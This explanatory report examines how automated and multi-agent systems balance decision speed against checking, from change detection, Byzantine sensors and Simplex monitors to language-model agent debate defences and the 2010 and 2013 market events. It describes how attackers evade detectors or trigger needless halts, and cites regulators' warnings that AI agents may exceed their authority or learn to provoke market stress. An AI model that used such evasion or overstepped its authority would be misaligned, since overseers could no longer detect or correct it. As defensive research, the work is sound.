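A single odd reading may be noise, so a detector has to wait for more evidence unless the error is large. Sequential change detection, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) reviews, is the study of how to raise an alarm soon after a change without raising too many false ones. A standard method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

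$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $p_0(x_t)$ is the probability that a normal sensor gives the reading $x_t$, and $p_1(x_t)$ is the probability that a corrupted one does. The score rises when a reading fits corruption better and falls, though never below 0, when it fits normal operation better. The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

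A threshold of $\ln A$ keeps false alarms at least $A$ readings apart on average. Once the corruption starts, the score rises by an average of $D$ per reading, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between corrupted and normal readings. The delay is therefore roughly

$$\frac{\ln A}{D}$$

If each reading provides 0.1 nats of information (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms), limiting false alarms to one per 10,000 readings means a detection delay of about 92 readings. Limiting them to one per million means a delay of about 138. At ten readings a second, an operator who accepts an extra 4.6 seconds of delay gets a false alarm about every 28 hours instead of every 17 minutes. The extra delay is usually worth accepting, but not for a vehicle that has to brake within a second.

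Smaller errors take much longer to detect. If noise follows a normal distribution, a shift of $s$ standard deviations provides $s^2/2$ nats of information per reading, so 0.1 nats corresponds to a shift of about 0.45. Halving the shift reduces the information to a quarter and raises the delay from 92 to 368 readings. An attacker who makes an electricity meter understate consumption can therefore steal twice as much before the alarm by halving the shift, because the amount stolen per reading halves but the number of readings quadruples.

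The formula also assumes that the defender knows what corrupted readings look like. An attacker who chooses an unexpected pattern can cause a longer delay or avoid detection.

#### Several sensors, some of them Byzantine

Pooling data from several sensors shortens the detection delay. If five sensors detect the same change and each provides 0.1 nats per step, a control centre gets 0.5 nats per step. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay falls from 92 steps to about 18.

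Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai (2016), in *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection*, study what happens when an attacker controls some of the sensors. Suppose one of the five is Byzantine. It can send alarming readings when nothing has happened, so the centre leaves out the highest score when it adds up the sensors' scores. When a real change occurs, the Byzantine sensor can send normal readings, which keep its score near 0. The centre then leaves out an honest sensor's score, and only the other three honest sensors contribute.

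With $n$ sensors, of which up to $m$ may be Byzantine, the approximate delay under this rule is

$$\frac{\ln A}{(n-2m)\,D}$$

With one Byzantine sensor among five, the delay before the alarm is about 31 steps. With two, the delay rises to 92 steps, the same as for a single trusted sensor. If half the sensors are Byzantine, the denominator in the approximation is 0 and the alarm may never come. The approximation is most accurate when false alarms are very rare, and it assumes that the change affects every honest sensor.

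### Computation takes time

Randomised smoothing runs a policy on many noisy copies of an observation and takes the most common action, which adds computation to every decision. In Ahmed's path-finding study, each certificate used 32 noisy copies to choose the leading action and another 500 to estimate how often the policy chose it. Four robots making 64 decisions each would normally run the policy 256 times per episode, but smoothing at that setting would raise the total to more than 136,000.

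Extra copies also bring diminishing returns. Even if all $n$ copies choose the same action, the system can conclude only that the action's true share is probably at least $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. The largest radius it can certify is therefore

$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right)$$

With Ahmed's noise of 0.10 and an error chance of 0.1 per cent, this gives:

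| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 |
| 500 | 0.22 |
| 5,000 | 0.30 |
| 50,000 | 0.36 |

A graphics processor can run many copies at once, so smoothing doesn't have to take hundreds of times as long. But the robot then has to carry and power the processor.

Adversarial training takes extra time before deployment instead of during operation. Ahmed's training repeatedly searched for harmful changes to observations, with five steps per search, and the second recipe added 50,000 steps of simulated experience. On the floor, each robot still runs one network of the original size once per decision, so its decision delay is the same as an undefended robot's. Of the defences with good experimental results, this is the clearest case of resisting corruption without slowing decisions.

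Other defences add little delay unless someone attacks. ROBOSAC stops searching as soon as it finds a subset of partners that agrees with the car's own detector. If the detector takes 50 milliseconds per run, a car with honest partners may need only two runs, or 100 milliseconds. In the earlier example with 20 per cent attackers, the car needs three attempts on average, but near-certain success requires up to 12, which take 650 milliseconds including the first run. The car travels almost 20 metres in that time, so its driving software must allow for the longer delay even if it is rare.

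### Language-model agents wait for each other

Language models are slow compared with the networks that steer robots, and in a discussion they have to wait for one another. In Self-Anchored Consensus, the method by Lee and colleagues, agents need their neighbours' answers before they can score them, and they must finish scoring before they revise their own. Six rounds therefore take at least 13 model calls in sequence, and each step lasts until the slowest agent finishes. If each call takes 10 seconds, the group needs over two minutes, whereas an immediate vote takes 10 seconds because all the agents can answer at once.

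Most of the benefit came early. The table shows honest agents' average accuracy on 500 mathematics problems, in a group of seven with one attacker and a sparse network.

| Rounds completed | Model calls | Weak agents right | Strong agents right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 42.9% | 67.9% |
| 1 | 21 | 42.9% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 35 | 55.8% | 69.2% |
| 3 | 49 | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| 6 | 91 | 60.0% | 70.6% |

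Stopping after three rounds would have cut the number of calls by nearly half and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On a set of 30 common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell between rounds with no clear trend, so a group could run more rounds without becoming more accurate.

The number of calls also understates how much work a larger group adds. Each agent reads all its neighbours' answers in one call, so doubling a fully connected group from 7 to 14 agents doubles the calls but more than quadruples the answers read per round, from 42 to 182. Lee and colleagues count calls but don't measure running times or tokens, which would give a better idea of the delay. Repeated calls were expensive, so they tested several commercial models on small samples, which limits the evidence for the defence.

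Inspection can take less time. In a chain of three agents, an Inspector that checks both messages before delivery raises the number of sequential calls from three to five. The Challenger, which only gives agents permission to object, adds a few words to each call and takes much longer only when an agent objects. In tests by Huang and colleagues, both defences recovered most of the lost programming performance, so a designer with little time could reasonably try the Challenger first.

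### Fast choices in robot swarms

A swarm is a large group of simple robots without a leader. *Efficient Decision-Making in a Self-Organizing Robot Swarm* (Valentini, Hamann and Dorigo, 2015) examines how 100 small robots called Kilobots choose the better of two sites. Each robot visits the site it currently favours, measures its quality and then advertises it to nearby robots, for longer if the site is better. It then adopts the majority opinion among its neighbours. This majority rule was considerably faster but less accurate than an earlier method in which each robot copies one random neighbour. Consulting more neighbours also made decisions faster and less accurate.

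A simplified model shows why. Suppose site A is twice as good as site B, so robots advertise it for twice as long. If a share $x$ of a very large swarm favours A, the share of advertisements for A is

$$y = \frac{2x}{1+x}$$

If each advertisement favours A with probability $y$, a robot that copies one advertisement will favour A in the next round with probability $y$, while a robot that takes the majority of three will favour it with probability $3y^2 - 2y^3$.

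| Share that favours A at the start | Copying one advertisement | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% favour A after 7 rounds | 99% favour A after 3 rounds |
| 10% | 99% favour A after 10 rounds | The swarm settles on B |

The majority rule amplifies whichever opinion is ahead. If fewer than about 12 per cent of the robots favour A, the better site, at the start, the swarm settles on the worse one. This threshold rises towards a third as robots listen to more neighbours. An attacker who falsifies only the earliest quality readings could therefore decide the outcome. Copying is slower, which gives the true difference in quality time to correct a false start. With copying, however, a few robots that never stop advertising B can prevent full agreement.

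Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tried a different defence in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*. A blockchain is a shared record that members store in many copies and extend in blocks. Physical robots worked together to estimate a feature of their environment, and each paid tokens to submit an estimate. Robots whose estimates fitted the group's got tokens back, and the others lost theirs. Byzantine robots gradually ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the result.

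This defence takes time because the swarm has to collect enough estimates to expose a bad robot, and each estimate has to reach the other robots' copies of the record. Robots with short-range radios may have to meet before they can exchange blocks. The delay is acceptable for a slow survey of a field but far too long for avoiding a collision.

### When waiting makes a decision worse

Checking can save time overall if corruption causes delays. In one of the foraging tasks that Andam and colleagues attacked, episodes became nearly four times as long. A defence that prevented this but made every step 10 per cent slower would still let the team finish much sooner. Without an attack, the same defence would only slow the team down.

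Waiting can also reduce accuracy, because data become outdated. Suppose a robot measures the position of a person who walks at 2 metres per second. Each reading has a random error of about 1 metre, and a new one arrives every 50 milliseconds. Averaging $n$ readings reduces the random error, but the average describes where the person was a moment ago. The typical error in metres is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \big(0.05\,(n-1)\big)^2}$$

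| Readings | Time from first to last | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 1.00 m |
| 6 | 0.25 s | 0.48 m |
| 20 | 0.95 s | 0.98 m |
| 30 | 1.45 s | 1.46 m |

The robot does best with six readings. With twenty, it waits nearly a second and gains almost nothing, and with thirty it would do better to trust the first reading. For a car at 20 metres per second, the best number is just two. A robot that also estimates speed can correct for most of the lag, but it usually calculates speed from the same readings, so a forged position corrupts both estimates.

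## How do working systems balance speed against checking?

Many working systems act immediately while a lightweight automatic check runs alongside. They save slower checks for when agents disagree or a mistake would be irreversible. This keeps most decisions fast, but an attacker may be able to trigger the slower checks.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture pairs a fast controller whose safety is unproven with a simple, verified one. Engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, and Crenshaw (2008) summarises the approach as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

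*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) gives the example of sorting a list. Engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but can't prove it for a faster one. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add, delete or change any, and then checks in a single pass that they are in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

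With a moving machine, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check whether the machine could still recover after carrying it out:

1. The fast controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could keep the machine safe from that state, the machine carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

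Suppose a warehouse robot's simple controller does nothing but brake. The monitor lets the robot keep its speed $v$ until the next check if

$$d \ge v\,\Delta + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $d$ is the clear distance ahead, $\Delta$ is the time until the next check and $a$ is the braking deceleration. At 2 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.2 metres. The calculation takes almost no time, and it works even if the fast controller contains a backdoor.

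The monitor still works only if $d$ is accurate. If a forged reading shows 5 clear metres when a shelf is 1 metre away, the monitor approves the command and the robot hits the shelf. A designer who knows that readings are wrong by at most 0.3 metres can require 1.5 metres of clearance instead of 1.2. This handles small errors but makes the robot brake more often in narrow aisles, and no margin is large enough if an attacker can forge any reading. The monitor therefore needs a sensor that an attacker is unlikely to corrupt along with the fast controller's.

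Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary one can handle. A backup can also be a single manoeuvre. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an automatic system that prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, in which the backup is a fixed roll and pull.

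*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same principle to controllers that learn. These are too unpredictable to be given full control over safety, so a monitor calculates which states the machine could reach and switches to a backup controller if the danger is too great. The backup may perform worse, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) points out.

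In a group, one robot's emergency stop can cause a collision with the robot behind it, so the monitor has to check all the robots' movements together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this without proving in advance that the backup controller is safe. At each step, the system looks for a complete backup plan that is safe from the next state, and it keeps the last plan that passed. The paper proves that the method prevents collisions in groups of simulated F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands. The proof assumes that the monitor's model of the aircraft is correct.

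### A fast path for agreement

A group can also save time by running its full agreement protocol only when members disagree. Castro and Liskov's protocol normally needs five successive messages between a client's request and the reply. Kotla, Alvisi and colleagues (2007) reduced this to three in *Zyzzyva*, provided that every computer responds correctly. With four computers, one of which may be Byzantine, it works as follows:

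1. The client sends a request to the primary, which numbers it and forwards it to the others.
2. All four computers carry out the request immediately and send their results to the client.
3. If all four results match, the client accepts them.
4. If only three match, the client sends the computers proof of the match and waits for three of them to confirm it.

If each message takes 10 milliseconds, the fast path takes 30 milliseconds and Castro and Liskov's protocol always takes 50. The slow path takes 70 if the client waits 20 milliseconds for a missing result before starting the extra exchange. The fast path therefore saves time on average only if it succeeds for more than half of requests, and one computer that doesn't respond is enough to block it for every request.

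Switching between two paths can also introduce new errors. In 2017, ten years after *Zyzzyva* appeared, Ittai Abraham and colleagues, including two of its designers, showed that its replicas could disagree when they replaced a faulty primary.

Language-model agents could use a simpler version, in which three agents answer separately and discuss the question only if their answers differ. However, unanimous agents can still be wrong, as Kohli's judges sometimes were, and the system would then accept the wrong answer without discussion. A system can therefore reasonably skip the discussion when its agents agree, but it should still check their answer against an independent record.

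### Checks that depend on what can be undone

Designers can match the amount of checking to how hard an action is to reverse. Suppose a false input leads to a wrong action with probability $p$, a check catches a share $q$ of these errors, and an uncaught error costs $L$, including the cost of undoing it. A check that costs $c$ is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,L > c$$

The table applies this to the travel company's agents, with $p$ at 0.1 per cent and $q$ at 90 per cent.

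| Action | Loss from an error | Average saving from a check |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a hotel room with free cancellation | $5 | Less than 1 cent |
| Pay a known supplier, with a day to recall the money | $200 | 18 cents |
| Send $20,000 to a new account, with no recall | $20,000 | $18 |

If a human check costs $1, only the last action needs one. But the calculation uses a fixed $p$, whereas an attacker will look for actions that nobody checks. Someone who wants $20,000 could request a hundred payments of $200. The company therefore needs to limit the total that all its agents together can send to one recipient.

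A designer can also make an action easier to reverse, for instance by holding payments to new accounts for a day. Stock exchanges sometimes cancel trades after they execute. CME Group (2010), which runs a large futures exchange, called for uniform rules on cancelling or repricing clearly erroneous trades.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

Financial markets are the best documented case of many automated agents acting on shared inputs. On 6 May 2010, major US share indices fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and recovered almost as quickly. According to the *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013), a consultation paper by the US futures regulator (CFTC), a large investor had used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program based the size of its orders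 on recent trading volume and ignored the price.

According to the official staff report of September 2010, the program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's volume. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would sell 4,500 in the next. If other traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until volume doubled, it would sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had arrived.

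Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., the program sold about 35,000 contracts. According to the report passage quoted by Mother Jones (2010), investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts net in that time, while those adding to theirs bought only about 50,000. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

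At that moment, an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. During such a pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completes no trades (IFM, 2011). Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33.

CME Group credits the pause with leading to the recovery. It has an interest in saying so, but the staff report also describes buyers returning during those five seconds. A single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. The pause also didn't protect every linked market. According to the staff report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier values. Exchanges later cancelled these trades.

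Checking whether the data were authentic would not have prevented the crash, because the prices and volumes were genuine. Each program's trades became inputs for the others. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-speed traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days, which is evidence against the popular view that they were to blame. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, saw no single culprit and noted that bad economic news from Europe had already made traders nervous (Chilton, 2010, *Crash Cart*).

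### A false news post in April 2013

Three years later, a false input did move prices. At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, according to KQED, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by 0.93 per cent in three minutes, briefly wiping out $136.5 billion of value (Reuters, 2013, *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet*). The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12 p.m., and prices quickly recovered. US prosecutors later alleged that a member of the Syrian Electronic Army had hijacked the account (U.S. Department of Justice, *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army*).

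A five-second pause would probably have been too short here, because the denial took five minutes. After the 2010 crash, an official advisory committee had said that the pause worked well but might be too short if major news broke (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

US exchanges began introducing longer pauses in the same month as the false post. If a share's price leaves a band around its average over the previous five minutes and doesn't return within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Separate rules halt the whole market when the S&P 500 falls by 7, 13 or 20 per cent in a day, but the drop after the false post was far too small to trigger them.

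It is unclear how much of the selling came from programs that read the post and how much from people or from programs that reacted to falling prices. The CFTC asked trading firms whether their systems used social media and how they verified it. It also asked about "reasonability checks" on incoming data. Such checks would catch an impossible price more easily than a plausible news report.

Regulators' recent concerns about AI follow from both events. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using similar AI models could take the same positions and sell together in a crisis. It also warned that a model might learn to profit from market stress and act to cause it. In December 2025, FINRA, which oversees brokers in the United States, warned in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed their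 authority, and that their many steps could be hard to audit. It suggested that firms consider where people should oversee agents and how to record and restrict what agents do.

### Faster military decisions

Armed forces want faster decisions because targets move, an opponent may strike first, and sensors collect more data than staff can read. An ExecutiveGov article promoting a defence conference describes the US Department of War's aim as "decision advantage" and reports that the department already uses commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil.

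The argument for caution is that an adversary has a strong incentive to supply false data, and a faster system acts on that data before a second source can contradict it. Commercial models learn partly from public text, which an adversary can write. ExecutiveGov also cites an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point in which an adversary manipulates how its vehicles look in the images used to train a target-recognition system.

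Faster analysis can leave more time for checking. Suppose a mobile missile launcher will stay in place for ten minutes. If staff need eight minutes to find it in the images, they have two left to check the target. If software finds it in one minute, they have nine. But the extra time doesn't improve checking if commanders strike as soon as the software reports a target.

Official US documents from 2025 focus on the quality of AI systems and their data. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July, calls for secure and resilient AI in national security and for agencies to share information about threats. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends verifying where data came from and controlling its quality. *AI for Military Decision-Making*, an independent study by Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner and colleagues (2025), looks more closely at how people use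 these systems. It recommends defining each system's scope clearly and training operators thoroughly, because a system may fail outside the conditions it was built for and people may trust it too much.

A commander could also require more checks for actions that are harder to reverse. Software might redirect a surveillance drone by itself, while a strike would require a person's approval and confirmation from a second source that doesn't rely on the same data. This is harder in defence. If a missile will hit a ship in one minute, a two-minute check would finish too late, so people have to set the rules beforehand, including where and when the system may fire.

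### What a person can check in time

Having people on duty doesn't guarantee a quick response. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital launched software that conflicted with its existing code and sent orders by mistake. Knight lost about $440 million, and by some accounts people took about 40 minutes to intervene. A year later, the CFTC was unsure whether the people monitoring such systems had enough training and authority to stop them. It observed that much of the human work had moved to designing systems beforehand and managing their failures.

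A person needs only a few seconds to answer a narrow question, such as whether a camera image shows someone in an aisle. Tracing the sources behind an agent's summary takes much longer. A reviewer who sees only the summary and an "approve" button will probably approve almost everything.

Automated advice can make people less attentive. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. People with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that it didn't point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. The experiment is old and the task was artificial, but the same problem could easily affect someone who reviews a language model's confident reports.

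False alarms cause a different problem. They take up reviewers' time and teach them that an alarm usually means nothing. In its 2013 consultation, the CFTC asked how firms could reduce false positives in the alerts that warn human monitors about unusual markets, as the law firm Skadden (2013) noted. Even when reviewers examine every alert carefully, a queue can build up. If alerts arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$ and a review takes an average time $s$, a standard model gives the average time from alert to decision as

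$$\frac{s}{1-\lambda s}$$

If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each alert, the delay is three minutes at 100 alerts an hour and six minutes at 110, so a 10% increase in workload doubles the delay.

### When stopping is dangerous

A pause is useful only if the situation doesn't get worse in the meantime. A car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres while a distracted driver takes three seconds to regain control. Stopping in a fast lane may cause a rear-end crash. A better backup would steer the car to the side of the road, but this needs working sensors and a clear path.

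A power grid has to keep supply and demand in balance at every moment. If a power station fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall at a rate of about

$$\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2HS}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the missing power, $S$ is the capacity of the running generators, and $H$ is how long the energy stored in their rotating parts could supply their full output. With a 10 per cent shortfall, a normal frequency of 50 hertz and an $H$ of 5 seconds, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. Without any other response, it would reach 49 hertz in two seconds. In continental Europe, automatic equipment starts to disconnect customers at 49 hertz.

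No power grid operator can review frequency readings in two seconds, so equipment has to respond first by disconnecting customers automatically. People can still decide how to restore normal service, which takes minutes or hours. An attacker who forges a frequency reading could make the equipment disconnect customers for no reason, so many separate devices measure frequency locally instead of relying on one central feed.

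### Attacks that trigger halts

An attacker who can't make a system do something harmful may still be able to make it stop by exploiting its safeguards. A forged obstacle can keep a robot in its braking mode, one silent computer can block a fast path, and a handful of extra alerts can overload a reviewer.

One remedy is to require independent evidence before the system halts. Suppose three different sensors each detect a real hazard 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent.

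| Alarms required for a halt | Real hazards detected | Can one forged alarm cause a halt? | Detected if an attacker silences one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 99.99% | Yes | 99.8% |
| Two | 99.3% | No | 90.3% |
| All three | 85.7% | No | 0% |

Requiring two alarms before halting a whole warehouse is a sensible compromise. One alarm should be enough to make a robot brake when it is about to hit a person, because braking needlessly does far less harm than failing to brake.

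Designers can also limit how much activity each alarm stops. A robot can slow down before it halts, and a warehouse can close one aisle instead of the whole floor. Similarly, when an exchange pauses trading in one share, trading in other shares continues.

The length of a halt matters too. In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019). A single forged reading could therefore disable the fast controller permanently. Phan and colleagues added a way to switch back, and they retrain the fast controller after it proposes an unsafe command. Their tests included a rover crossing an obstacle field and a controller for an artificial pancreas. Retraining adds a risk, because an attacker who forges readings may teach the fast controller to avoid safe actions.

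An attacker can keep a robot in backup mode by repeating the trigger, even if the robot is designed to switch back. If it returns to normal ten seconds after an alarm, one forged alarm every ten seconds is enough. A shorter wait forces the attacker to send more forgeries, which makes the attack easier to notice, but the robot may then switch back and forth when its sensors are merely noisy. Trust scores can help, but as in connected cars, an attacker could discredit an honest source.

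Because designers can't prevent every needless halt, improving the backup is worthwhile. In Sha's sorting example, an attacker who makes the fast program fail every time can slow the system only to the speed of the simple program. Engineers can reduce that slowdown by proving a faster program correct and using it as the backup.
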